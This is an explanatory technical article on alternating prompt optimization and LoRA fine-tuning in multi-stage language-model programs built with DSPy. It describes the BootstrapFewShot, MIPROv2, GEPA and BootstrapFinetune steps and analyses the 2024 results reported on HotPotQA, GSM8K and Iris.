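# Alternating prompt optimization and fine-tuning in multi-stage language-model programs

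## Language-model programs and the two things that can be tuned in them

A language-model program is ordinary code that calls a language model several times and passes text between the calls. Each call is a stage, which many papers call a module, and handles one part of the task with its own prompt, inputs and outputs. Developers build such programs to answer questions from large document collections, for example, or to check claims against an encyclopedia. They can tune both the prompts and the model's weights. In 2024 three researchers at Stanford proposed alternating between the two by optimizing the prompts, fine-tuning the model on the program's own successful runs, and then optimizing the prompts again.

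A common alternative to a program is an agent that appends every step to one growing prompt. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, object that this design carries unnecessary context from step to step and makes subtasks hard to test separately. In a program, the code specifies exactly which inputs each stage receives, so a developer can test one stage alone. This is a good part of the reason to write programs, so it matters whether tuning preserves it.

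### A question-answering program with three stages

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tried the alternation on a program for HotPotQA, a collection of questions that each need two Wikipedia pages to answer. The program has to find those pages among 5 million page abstracts. In outline, the code does this:

```
passages = none
repeat for stage 1, then stage 2:
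    query    = stage(passages, question)
    passages = passages + top 3 results for query, minus duplicates
answer = stage 3(passages, question)
```

Stage 1 receives only the question and writes a search query. ColBERTv2, a retrieval model that stays fixed throughout, returns three passages. Stage 2 receives the question and those passages and writes another query. Stage 3 receives the question and everything found so far and writes a short answer. Each stage writes some reasoning before its output, but the code does not pass that reasoning to later stages. It does not pass stage 1's query to stage 2 either.

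Soylu and colleagues show one complete run in which every stage uses the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct. The question was which animal subject to Foster's rule is the smallest North American deer. Foster's rule is the biological principle that species on islands tend to evolve to be larger or smaller than their mainland relatives. Stage 1's reasoning text instead described it as a formula for estimating a mammal's weight from the area of its ears, so the search query included "ear surface area". The search returned a useful page on the Key deer of Florida, as well as one on a shrew and one on a fungus with the common name "rabbit ears". Stage 2 then searched for "Key deer smallest North American deer", although the first passage already stated this. That search added one new passage, about a South American deer. Stage 3 had no passage on Foster's rule and wrote that the rule refers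 to endangered deer in the Florida Keys, but it still gave the correct answer, "Key deer".

### Prompts, weights, metric and trace

A prompt is the text the model receives at a stage. It has a fixed part and slots that the code fills with the question and the passages. The plain prompt, which a stage has before any optimization, is very short. It contains an instruction to produce a search query (or an answer) from the given fields, a layout to follow, and the opening words of a reasoning step. An optimized prompt adds material chosen by an algorithm, such as reworded instructions or worked examples of the stage's task. Soylu and colleagues allowed up to three worked examples per stage.

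Stages 1 and 2 start with identical plain prompts. With the same model in both, they differ at first only in the passages they receive. Prompt optimization then gives each stage its own examples.

The weights are the numbers inside the model, about seven billion of them in this case, that determine which text it produces for a given prompt. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen pairs of prompt and output, so that those outputs become more probable. Soylu and colleagues did not retrain all seven billion. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

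$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$, whose smaller dimension is the rank $r$. In these experiments ($r = 32$, $\alpha = 64$), a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix gains 262,144 new numbers beside its 16.8 million original ones, or one for every 64. Together, the new numbers form an adapter. Unless it has been merged into the base model, a developer can remove the adapter to restore the original model.

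The three stages share one adapter. Soylu and colleagues pooled the training pairs from all stages and used the resulting model for every stage, so training on stage 3's outputs also changes the weights that stage 1 uses. Ziems and colleagues note that each stage could have separate weights, though their experiments also used a single shared adapter.

The metric is the function that scores a run. HotPotQA uses exact match, which requires the program's answer to equal the reference answer after the code normalizes capitalization, surrounding spaces and punctuation. Only the metric receives the reference answer. A trace is the record of one run. Ziems and colleagues write each entry as $\langle M_t, q_t, o_t \rangle$, where $M_t$ is the stage that ran at step $t$, $q_t$ is its input and $o_t$ is its output. The trace of the Key deer run has three entries, and the program's answer is an exact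 match.

### The objective, and why nobody can solve it directly

Soylu and colleagues state the goal as one formula:

$$\underset{\Theta,\,\Pi}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,m)\in X}\mu\big(\Phi_{\langle\Theta,\Pi\rangle}(x),\,m\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the program, $\Pi$ the prompts of all its stages and $\Theta$ their weights. $X$ is the training set, $x$ is one question from it, and $m$ is the information the metric $\mu$ uses to score the result, in this case the reference answer. The goal is to choose the prompts and weights together to maximize the average score over the training questions.

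Neural networks normally learn by following gradients, which give the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would raise the score. Computing a gradient requires an unbroken chain of smooth operations from the weight to the score. The program breaks that chain because the search query is a string of words, for which the retriever returns the top three passages. A slight change to a weight usually leaves the query unchanged, so the score stays the same. A slightly larger change can alter one word of the query, and the retriever may then return completely different passages. The prompts are also strings, so they cannot be changed by tiny amounts.

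One could instead train each stage separately on examples of good outputs, but nobody has written those examples. HotPotQA supplies answers but not the ideal first query for each of the thousand training questions.

Trying every configuration is also infeasible. Choosing three worked examples from 100 candidates for each of three stages allows about $4 \times 10^{15}$ combinations, and scoring each one requires running the whole program on a batch of questions. Changes to the instructions and weights add more possibilities.

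The solution is to let the program make its own examples. The program runs on the training questions, and an outcome filter keeps the traces whose final answer scores well enough. Both kinds of tuning then treat whatever each stage wrote in those traces as if it were a correct label. The filter would keep the trace of the Key deer run, and all three of its entries would become candidate examples.

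### The role of each stage

A stage's role is the job its designer gave it: what it may read, what it must output and what it must not do. The code specifies the first two with a signature, a one-line declaration such as "context, question -> search_query". Signatures come from DSPy, a framework for writing and tuning language-model programs (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023). A signature can also carry an instruction, where a developer could put prohibitions, but Soylu and colleagues wrote none for this program. The last column below is therefore inferred from the design, which they describe as searching for passages until the program can answer the question "faithfully".

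| Stage | May read | Must output | Must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First query | The question | One search query for a page that the question depends on | Answer the question, or build the query around an answer recalled from the model's memory |
| 2. Second query | The question and the passages from the first search | One search query for what those passages leave open | Answer the question, or search again for what the passages already state |
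| 3. Answer | The question and all passages found | A short answer that the passages support | Fill a gap in the evidence from memory or invention |

Judged by this table, stage 1 performed its task in the Key deer run, though clumsily. Stage 2 failed at its task, and so did stage 3, which output a made-up meaning for Foster's rule.

One run is weak evidence, but figures from Khattab and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tested a simpler program that searches HotPotQA's pages once and then answers. With GPT-3.5 and optimized prompts, it answered 42.3% of the development questions correctly but retrieved both needed passages for only 36.0%. So for at least 6.3% of the questions, the answer was right even though part of the evidence was missing. Some of those questions may need only one of their two pages. For the rest, the model presumably knew the answer or guessed it, and the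 exact-match score is the same either way.

Khattab and colleagues give an example of a stricter metric that also requires the answer to appear in a retrieved passage. The Key deer run would meet this requirement because a passage names the animal. The notation of Ziems and colleagues also allows a metric to score the whole trace.

A loose metric can also let optimization change the form of a stage's output. In another of Khattab and colleagues' tests, a one-stage program had to answer school mathematics problems directly, with no field for reasoning. Two rounds of prompt optimization raised GPT-3.5's score on the development questions from 24.0% to 64.7%. The researchers read the optimized prompts and found that the worked examples had the model reason inside the answer field. The metric did not penalize this because it extracted only the final number. This is harmless if a person wants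 the number, but a later stage that expected a bare answer would have received a paragraph of reasoning.

### Where the method comes from

The alternation combines two lines of research, one of which is self-training on successful reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter model a few examples of written reasoning and had it reason through thousands of questions. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, then repeated the loop with the improved model. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8%.

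A second technique brought it to 72.5%. Where the model had failed, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and collected the reasoning the model then produced. They deleted the hint before training, so the examples looked as if the model had reasoned without it.

Zelikman and colleagues already recognized that the outcome filter can keep bad reasoning. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, whatever the reasoning. They found correct answers supported by arguments that merely restated the question, and they left the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem. However, when crowdworkers compared explanations from before and after training for questions the model got right both times, they tended to prefer the later ones.

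The other line is context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it is not. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had a prompt of 4,600 words, made of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. It worked, but it took up room in the model's limited input and cost computation at every use. So they trained the model without the prompt to match its own predictions with the prompt, by minimizing

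$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model, $p_\theta$ the model in training, and $D_{KL}$ a measure of how far the second set of predictions lies from the first. Human raters still preferred the prompted model, though only about 53% of the time.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method. The same model serves as teacher, with a long, detailed prompt, and as student, with a minimal one. On ten language tasks, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after it, against 43.4 for the teacher, and needed about an eleventh of the tokens. Training therefore carried over most, but not all, of the prompt's effect. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a model given a bare prompt solved 40.8%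 of test problems before a weight update and 59.1% after it. The unedited model solved 67.4% with sixteen worked solutions in its prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) names safety and alignment prompts as "prime candidates" for the same treatment.

DSPy brought self-generated examples to programs with several stages. Its optimizers could place filtered traces in prompts or use them as training data, and Khattab and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, T5-Large, on traces that a larger model had produced with optimized prompts. Soylu and colleagues then used a single model throughout and optimized the prompts both before and after fine-tuning. Their training step has elements of both lines of research. Like STaR, it selects traces by outcome. Before training, it also replaces each optimized prompt with the plain one, so that the model learns to produce without worked examples what it had produced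 with them.

### From readable prompts to weights

Fine-tuning can move behaviour specified in a prompt into the model's weights. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search among the behaviours a fixed model can already reach, whereas fine-tuning changes which behaviours it can reach. The fine-tuned model still needs a prompt, so the two remain interdependent.

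Askell and colleagues counted it as an advantage of prompts that people can easily interpret them, and DSPy saves an optimized program as a plain-text file that anyone can open. If the worked examples in stage 2's prompt taught the model to search for information it already had, a developer could find those examples in the file and delete them. After fine-tuning, the model might make the same unnecessary searches even with a plain prompt, and the file would contain nothing to delete. The developer would need another way to check whether the stage still does the job listed in the table.

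## The alternation, step by step

How much of a prompt's effect ends up in the weights depends on details of the procedure, above all on which prompt the model receives during training. A prompt-optimization step (P) changes the prompts and leaves the weights alone. A weight-training step (W) does the reverse. P→W→P runs them in this order:

```
prompts_1 = optimize_prompts(base_weights, plain_prompts)
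weights_1 = train_weights(base_weights, prompts_1)
prompts_2 = optimize_prompts(weights_1, prompts_1)
return program(weights_1, prompts_2)
```

Every step uses the same training questions and metric. Soylu and colleagues expected the first P to help because better prompts make more runs succeed, which gives W more to train on. They expected the second P to help because it can adjust the prompts to the fine-tuned model. They say they do not yet understand why both kinds of tuning matter.

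### Choosing worked examples from successful runs

For P, the 2024 experiments used BootstrapFewShot with random search, which is still the default in DSPy. "Bootstrap" here means that the program produces its own examples. From the 1,000 HotPotQA training questions, Soylu and colleagues drew 100 for producing examples and another 250 for comparing candidate prompts. The program ran on the 100 questions, and the outcome filter kept a trace only if

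$$\mu(\Phi(x), m) \geq \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold. With exact match, which scores an answer as either 0 or 1, the threshold is 1 and only correct answers pass.

The optimizer then draws up to three of the surviving traces at random and splits them by stage. The first entry of each trace becomes a worked example for stage 1, the second for stage 2 and the third for stage 3. The optimizer scores the resulting program on the 250 comparison questions, repeats this for six candidates and keeps the best one.

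This search covers very few of the possible combinations. Mistral-7B answered 17.2% of the test questions correctly with plain prompts. At that rate, 100 questions would yield about 17 usable traces. There are 680 ways to choose three of them, and the optimizer tries at most six. Even so, testing six candidates on 250 questions takes 1,500 runs of the program, or 4,500 model calls.

The search never scores a stage by itself, so an example with an unnecessary second query can stay in the prompt if the other two examples in the set are good.

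DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a guide to the current version, explains how the runs work. The optimizer runs a copy of the program whose prompts already contain some labelled items from the training set. Before each run, it removes the current question from those items so that the program can't copy the answer. Labelled items are of little use in a program with several stages, though. HotPotQA items contain no search queries, and DSPy's formatting code skips any example that lacks an output for the stage being prompted, so only stage 3 can use these items and the two query stages depend entirely on traces.

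The current random search also includes three fixed candidates: one with no examples, one with labelled items only, and one with examples from the training set in its original order. If the candidate with no examples scores highest, the examples were not helping.

The method's main advantage is that it needs few training examples and no second model to write prompts. DSPy's developers suggest plain BootstrapFewShot for around ten examples and the random search from about 50. Every traced example also records something the program really did. The drawback, according to *Optimizers*, DSPy's guide to choosing an optimizer, is that a set of examples tends to overfit the questions it came from, while a rewritten instruction tends to transfer better. A noisy metric also causes problems. If the metric itself calls a language model, some traces pass by luck and end up in the prompt.

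### Searching instructions: MIPROv2 and GEPA

MIPROv2 searches instructions and worked examples together. It also starts by running the program and filtering the traces. A language model, often stronger than the one the program uses, then receives the program's code, some of the data and some traces, and drafts many possible instructions for each stage. Finally, the optimizer picks an instruction and a set of examples for each stage, tries the combination on a small batch of questions, and records the score.

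With ten instructions and ten example sets per stage, a three-stage program would have a million possible combinations. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a surrogate model, a statistical predictor that takes little compute, to the scores so far and uses it to choose which combination to try next.

Instructions and examples are worth searching together because they interact. An instruction to write short queries will have little effect if the prompt also includes three examples with long ones, and an optimizer that tunes one and then the other may never try the combination that works. Searching both at once takes longer. DSPy's developers recommend MIPROv2 to people who can run at least 40 trials and have at least 200 examples, enough to keep the search from overfitting. MIPROv2 can also optimize instructions alone.

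GEPA changes only the instructions, and it uses more information about each failure than MIPROv2 does. MIPROv2 gets only a number from the metric, so it can only compare candidates by score. GEPA's metric also returns written feedback, which can address each stage separately. A second model, the reflection model, reads this feedback and proposes a new instruction. GEPA repeats this over a population of programs and returns the best one from the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats in every respect.

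For the Key deer run, a developer's metric could report that the second query searched for information already in the first passage. A score alone can't include that comment, so GEPA is the only one of these three optimizers that can use it. However, the developer has to write the code that detects the repeated search. If the feedback is only "wrong answer", the reflection model has little information to use, and DSPy's developers think MIPROv2 may do better on the same budget. They favour GEPA when the reflection model is strong and the feedback is detailed.

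A simple optimization run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes, according to the project's documentation, but a single run of GEPA or MIPROv2 can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls.

### The weight step in seven operations

W reuses the idea behind the worked examples, but it keeps every successful trace instead of three. In the 2024 experiments an extended version of BootstrapFinetune, DSPy's fine-tuning optimizer, performed seven operations:

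1. Run the program on all 1,000 training questions.
2. Apply the outcome filter.
3. Split each trace into pairs of prompt and output, one for each stage.
4. Replace the prompt in each pair with the stage's plain prompt.
5. Pool the pairs from all stages into one dataset.
6. Train one LoRA adapter on that dataset.
7. Install the resulting model in every stage.

The success rate in the first operation determines how much data is available for the sixth. If 17.2% of the 1,000 runs succeed, as with plain prompts, the result is 172 traces and, at three stages each, 516 pairs. At 33.8%, the rate with optimized prompts, the result is 338 traces and 1,014 pairs. These counts are only illustrative because both rates come from Mistral-7B's results on test questions, and success on the training questions may differ.

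Soylu and colleagues trained on the data five times over in batches of eight, which would mean about 320 weight updates in the first case and 630 in the second. They attached the adapter only to the query and key matrices of the model's attention layers. These matrices determine how strongly each piece of text draws on each earlier piece.

Even in the better case, the program got 662 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and those questions add nothing to the training set. The set is therefore weighted towards questions the program could already answer.

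The filter can greatly improve the fine-tuned model. DSPy's *Tutorial* on fine-tuning a classifier uses a one-stage program that sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories. GPT-4o-mini, the teacher, wrote reasoning and a label for 500 messages, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the results. The Llama model scored 51% on 100 new messages when trained on all the outputs, and 85% when trained only on those with the correct label. The teacher scored 55%. If the teacher labeled the 500 training messages with the same accuracy, the filter left about 275 examples, so roughly half the data produced a much better classifier.

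That is a single demonstration, and the conditions suited the filter because the metric checked the label that the stage produced. In the three-stage program, the metric checks only stage 3's answer, which is weaker evidence about the two queries.

### What the adapter learns to reproduce

Soylu and colleagues do not write out a training loss. The standard one for such pairs is the negative log-likelihood of the output:

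$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{(i,q,o)\in D}\ \sum_{j=1}^{|o|} \log P_{\theta_0,\phi}\big(o_j \mid p_i(q),\, o_{<j}\big)$$

Each item in the pooled dataset $D$ consists of a stage $i$, the input $q$ that the stage received, and the output $o$ it produced. $p_i(q)$ is the plain prompt of stage $i$ with the input filled in, $o_j$ is the $j$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the output, and $o_{<j}$ is the tokens before it. $\theta_0$ is the base weights, and $\phi$ is the adapter's weights. The loss falls as the recorded output becomes more probable.

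The output includes the stage's reasoning, and the loss weights every token equally. In the Key deer run, stage 1 wrote about ninety words of reasoning, most of it about the ear area of deer, then a ten-word query. If that trace were in the dataset, most of stage 1's tokens would train the model to reproduce the mistaken reasoning. The model would also be trained to reproduce stage 3's invented meaning for Foster's rule.

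The formula distinguishes stages only by their prompt and input. After the fourth operation, stages 1 and 2 use their shared plain prompt again, and two thirds of the training pairs use this query-writing prompt.

### Replacing the prompt, or leaving it in place

The fourth operation is prompt replacement, which causes training to move the optimized behaviour from the prompt into the adapter's weights. For example, a stage 2 prompt might contain three worked examples that all show short queries made of names, which lead the model to write similar queries. The training pair then shows the same kind of query after a plain prompt with no examples. Because nothing in the plain prompt accounts for the query's form, training has to change the adapter to make that output more probable.

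The training pair still includes the question and the passages, and only the fixed part of the prompt reverts to its plain form. But if stage 3 took a fact from one of its worked examples, the pair would show it stating that fact without a source in the prompt, which its role forbids.

The alternative is to train with the optimized prompt in place. The examples then remain in the prompt, and training changes how the model responds to them. A developer can still read and edit the prompt, but an edit may affect the trained model differently than it would have affected the base model.

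The two options also differ in how much there is to learn. Suppose a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, under the same prompt that produced them. On average, the first update then has no direction, because the probabilities of all possible outputs always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid p)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(o\mid p)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_o P_\theta(o\mid p) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

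Because the prompt is left in place, the training signal has to come from elsewhere. One source is the outcome filter, which removes some samples. Another is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. Soylu and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the recorded outputs were close to the model's most likely ones, and training on them makes those outputs even more likely.

Prompt replacement adds another source of training signal. The model produces the outputs with examples in its prompt and is then trained to reproduce them without the examples, so it would have something to learn even if every trace passed the filter. This is the mechanism of context distillation, except that the weight step trains on a single recorded output for each input instead of matching the full set of probabilities, and it uses only outputs from successful runs.

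### Which prompt the 2024 programs used after training

In Soylu and colleagues' pseudocode, W changes only the weights, and the optimized prompts pass on to the next step. Read literally, the pseudocode implies that a P→W program combines an adapter trained on plain prompts with prompts full of worked examples. However, Soylu and colleagues never explicitly say that the program returns to its optimized prompts after W.

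The reported scores suggest the opposite. On Iris, a task in which a one-stage program names a flower's species from four measurements, Llama-3-8B scored 48.0% with the plain prompt, 79.3% after P, 44.0% after P→W, and 79.3% again after P→W→P. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, going from 26.0% to 57.3%, then 30.7%, then 52.7%.

The training set had only 50 flowers, so W made at most a few dozen small updates. If the worked examples had still been in the prompt, those updates would have had to cancel nearly all of the examples' benefit, and the next prompt search would have had to restore it with examples of the same kind. A simpler explanation is that Soylu and colleagues tested P→W with the plain prompt. This isn't certain, since the test set also had only 50 flowers and scores varied a lot between runs. But in each of Llama-3's three runs, the score was lower after P→W than after P alone.

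Mistral-7B scored 33.8% on HotPotQA after P and 36.3% after P→W, which fits either reading. If the second score comes from plain prompts, the adapter alone provided the full benefit of the worked examples and a little more. If it comes from optimized prompts, the examples may still have accounted for most of the performance, and the adapter merely did no harm.

### What DSPy does by default now

Anyone who runs P→W→P in DSPy today with its default settings gets a somewhat different procedure from the published one.

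| Setting | 2024 experiments | Current DSPy default |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples per stage | Up to 3 | Up to 4 from traces, plus labelled items up to a total of 16 |
| Candidates in the random search | 6 | 16 |
| Prompt in the training pairs | Plain | Worked examples apparently stay in |
| Prompt after the weight step | Not stated; probably plain | Same worked examples as before |
| Weights | One adapter for all stages | One tuned model for all stages with the same base model |

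The most important change here is how the optimizer treats worked examples ("demos"). BootstrapFinetune now has an option, `exclude_demos`, that empties a stage's list of examples after training. It is off by default, so the stage keeps its examples. In a DSPy source code comment beside the line that empties the list, the developers ask what the correct behaviour should be.

The `exclude_demos` setting also seems to control what goes into the training pairs. DSPy's function for building a pair puts the instruction and a description of the fields first, then any worked examples it has received, the current input, and the output to learn. With `exclude_demos` off, it presumably receives the stage's examples, so DSPy appears to train with the optimized prompt in place by default. This seems at odds with the project's summary of BootstrapFinetune, which describes it as distilling a prompt-based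 program into weight updates.

Switching on `exclude_demos` brings the procedure closer to the 2024 version, but only for worked examples. An instruction written by MIPROv2 or GEPA is part of the stage's signature, which `exclude_demos` does not change. GEPA changes only instructions, so the option would not affect what it optimized. A developer who wants full prompt replacement has to restore the original instructions in the training data separately.

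A second option, `multitask`, controls whether stages share weights. It is on by default, so stages with the same base model share one fine-tuned model. When it is off, each stage has its own model. The illustration above would then require three training runs on 338 pairs each instead of one run on 1,014.

Sharing weights across stages reduces storage and serving requirements, and a skill learned at one stage can help another. Separate weights let a developer train, retrain or remove one stage's adapter without affecting the others. However, each stage then learns from a third of the data, and the outcome filter is no better at selecting good examples.

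The filter is also optional. When used alone, BootstrapFinetune trains on every trace unless the developer supplies a metric. BetterTogether, the DSPy optimizer that runs the alternation, passes its metric to the default weight step, so the filter is active there.

W also requires a model whose owner allows fine-tuning, whereas P works with any model that accepts text. For W, DSPy supports local models and those that Databricks and OpenAI offer for fine-tuning. DSPy's developers advise most teams to exhaust prompt optimization first, because W adds the cost of training and deploying new weights.

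### The second prompt step and the choice of a program

The second P repeats the first with the tuned model. The program runs again, the filter keeps the successful traces, and the optimizer builds and compares new sets of worked examples. It does not carry over the old examples. If they are still in the prompts, they affect the result only through the runs they help produce. GEPA and MIPROv2 can instead start from the instructions produced in the first P.

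The new examples come from the tuned model's own outputs. If W has made stage 2 more likely to search for information it already has, more of the traces will contain such searches, and some may enter the new prompts. Prompt optimization may also select a prompt with no examples, since DSPy always includes that candidate. This would be a good outcome if W had already had the same effect as the examples, because every later call would need a shorter prompt.

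The 2024 set-up has a small flaw here. W used all 1,000 training questions, and the second P drew its 250 comparison questions from the same set. At a success rate of 33.8%, the model would already have trained on its own correct runs for about 85 of those 250. The published test scores are unaffected because they come from other questions, but the optimizer chose its final prompts partly by how they scored on questions the model had trained on.

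DSPy now guards against this by holding out a tenth of the training set from the start, unless the developer supplies a separate validation set. It shuffles the remaining questions before each step and scores the program on the held-out ones afterward. A P→W→P run therefore produces four scored candidates: the original program and the versions after P, after P→W and after P→W→P. DSPy returns the candidate with the highest score, or the earliest in a tie. If a step fails, DSPy stops, sets a warning flag and returns the best program so far. If validation is switched off, it returns the latest version.

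The tie rule sensibly favours the program with less tuning, but the scores are rough. A tenth of 1,000 questions is 100, and a score of around 35% on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so chance can easily decide between candidates that differ by two or three points. The prompt optimizers also appear to receive the same held-out questions by default. If so, the versions that end with a P have an advantage, because the optimizer has already picked their prompts for doing well on those questions.

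The 2024 algorithm always returned the program from the last step. Under DSPy's rule, a developer who asks for P→W→P may get back a program with better prompts and unchanged weights, or the original program. The returned program comes with a list of all the candidates, their scores and the steps that produced them, so the developer can check whether the program contains trained weights.

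## What the alternation gains, and in which order to run it

The evidence for the alternation starts with a set of experiments from 2024, in which Soylu and colleagues compared eight strategies on three tasks with three models that are now old (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). They ran each combination with three random seeds, and the whole comparison took about 75 hours on A100 GPUs.

Only the HotPotQA program had several stages. The programs for GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and Iris (the flower task) each had a single stage that reasons and then answers, so two thirds of the results come from single-stage programs.

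The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, in the order Mistral / Llama 2 / Llama 3. Bold marks the best strategy for each model and task.

| Strategy | HotPotQA (3 stages) | GSM8K (1 stage) | Iris (1 stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, no tuning | 17.2 / 13.2 / 31.6 | 40.3 / 24.0 / 72.7 | 26.0 / 0.0 / 48.0 |
| P | 33.8 / 33.3 / **46.9** | 46.4 / 26.0 / 77.9 | 57.3 / 56.7 / 79.3 |
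| W | 22.9 / 12.2 / 34.8 | 40.7 / 24.0 / 75.1 | 29.3 / – / 37.3 |
| P→P | 33.8 / 32.6 / 46.5 | 47.7 / 24.7 / 77.6 | 59.3 / 64.0 / **82.0** |
| W→W | 24.0 / 13.0 / 34.4 | 42.8 / 24.1 / 44.1 | 38.0 / – / 39.3 |
| P→W | 36.3 / 32.7 / 42.8 | 47.3 / **27.3** / 77.6 | 30.7 / 26.7 / 44.0 |
| W→P | 33.0 / 34.2 / 43.6 | **48.3** / 26.6 / **78.9** | **66.7** / – / 78.7 |
| P→W→P | **37.6** / **34.8** / 46.7 | 46.8 / 26.3 / 77.0 | 52.7 / **65.3** / 79.3 |

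The dashes mark cases where W could not go first because Llama 2, with its plain prompt, got too few training flowers right to supply traces.

A strategy that combined prompt optimization (P) and fine-tuning (W) came out best in seven of the nine cases. P→W→P won three of them, W→P three and P→W one, so no order was consistently best. Soylu and colleagues had expected all three combinations to beat the other five strategies consistently, but with Llama 3 on HotPotQA, none of the three beat P alone.

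The headline figures, averaged across models and tasks, are relative gains of up to 60% over optimizing weights alone (W) and 6% over optimizing prompts alone (P). With Mistral on HotPotQA, P→W→P raised P's score from 33.8% to 37.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, or 11% in relative terms. Llama 2's relative gain was 4.5% and Llama 3 lost a little, so the average for the three models is about 5%. The 60% is large mainly because W is a weak baseline. It left Llama 2 on HotPotQA at 12.2%, a point below the untuned program.

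### What the weight step adds

P→P is a better baseline than P for measuring what W contributes to P→W→P, because it also searches for prompts twice and lacks only the weight training in between. W did not improve the average score over all nine cases, which was 52.0% for P→P and 51.8% for P→W→P.

The results behind the average differ by task, though. On GSM8K the two strategies tie at 50.0%. On Iris P→P leads by 2.7 points, but the test has only 50 flowers, so one flower changes a score by two points. On HotPotQA P→W→P leads by 2.1 points, mostly because of Mistral (3.8 points) and Llama 2 (2.2 points). The lead with Llama 3 is only 0.2 points.

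I don't think the HotPotQA gains for the two weaker models are due to chance, because every P→W→P run for those models scored higher than every run with P alone on 1,500 test questions. But the gains are small compared with those from P alone, which were between 15 and 20 points on this task for all three models. The data also can't show whether W helped because the program had several stages or because Mistral and Llama 2 had more to gain from better prompts on HotPotQA than on any other task except Iris, since HotPotQA was the only multi-stage program tested.

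### The Iris collapse

On Iris, fine-tuning after prompt optimization (P→W) erased almost all of the gain from prompt optimization alone (P). Accuracy fell to 30.7% for Mistral and 44.0% for Llama 3, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three species. Optimizing the prompts again after fine-tuning restored most of the gain for Mistral and all of it for Llama 3.

The P→W programs probably ran on plain prompts. If so, the fall means that training transferred very little of the worked examples' effect to the weights. If the success rates on the 50 training flowers matched those on the test set, Mistral had only about 29 traces to train on and Llama 3 about 40. Five passes in batches of eight would then give roughly 18 and 25 weight updates.

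The traces may also have been poor, since a guess passes the outcome filter a third of the time, whatever reasoning comes with it. Llama 2's score rose from 0.0% with the plain prompt to 26.7% after P→W. A model that never scores is probably failing to give its answer in the expected form, so the adapter may have learned to name a species without learning to tell the species apart.

Another possibility is that W damaged the model. W alone lowered Llama 3's score from 48.0% to 37.3%, and all three runs were below the untuned score. But it reached 78.7% after W→P, almost the same as after P alone, so the worked examples made up for any damage W had done.

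The results are therefore evidence against lasting damage, but they do not show how much of the drop came from the missing examples, the shortage of traces or the quality of those traces. Testing the trained weights with both the plain and the optimized prompts would have isolated the effect of the examples. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of comparison in *Learning, Fast and Slow* on models they had trained by reinforcement learning.

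### Training the weights twice

The worst result on a large test set was W→W with Llama 3 on GSM8K. The first weight step raised the score from 72.7% to 75.1%, and the second cut it to 44.1%. The three runs scored 52.2%, 36.6% and 43.4% after the second step, on 1,319 questions, so a single bad seed does not explain the drop. The same procedure did not hurt Mistral or Llama 2.

One explanation is that flaws built up as the model trained repeatedly on its own outputs. The filter removes wrong answers but keeps any quirks in the correct ones, and the next round of training reinforces those quirks.

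The scoring code may explain the drop. It takes the last number on the first line of the model's response, so a correct answer of "1200 more words" passes, but "1200 more words in 60 minutes" would be scored as 60 and fail. If the second round of training changed how Llama 3 phrased its answers, the score could fall by 30 points even if the arithmetic was still correct. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show whether this happened, but Soylu and colleagues do not publish any from these runs.

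The experiments also did not include a second W separated from the first by a prompt step. The result is therefore a reason to avoid consecutive weight steps, but it does not show how a longer alternation such as P→W→P→W would perform.

### Why both steps might matter

Soylu and colleagues proposed that prompt optimization (P) helps fine-tuning (W) by making more runs succeed. Comparing P→W→P with W→P partly tests this, since only the opening P differs. On HotPotQA, the opening P added 4.6 points for Mistral, 0.6 for Llama 2 and 3.1 for Llama 3. On GSM8K, it lowered each model's score by between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

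This partly fits the proposal. P almost doubled Mistral's success rate on HotPotQA but raised it only from 40.3% to 46.4% on GSM8K, where W would have had few extra traces to train on. But Llama 2 gained the least from the opening P, even though its success rate on HotPotQA rose by a factor of 2.5, the most of the three models, so the number of traces can't be the only factor. Training on equal numbers of traces from plain and optimized prompts would separate the effect of their quantity from that of their content.

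The other proposal was that the final P adjusts the prompts to the new weights. On HotPotQA, adding the final P to P→W raised scores by 1.3 to 3.9 points. But if the P→W programs had no worked examples, the final P also put examples back, and those examples alone might explain the gain.

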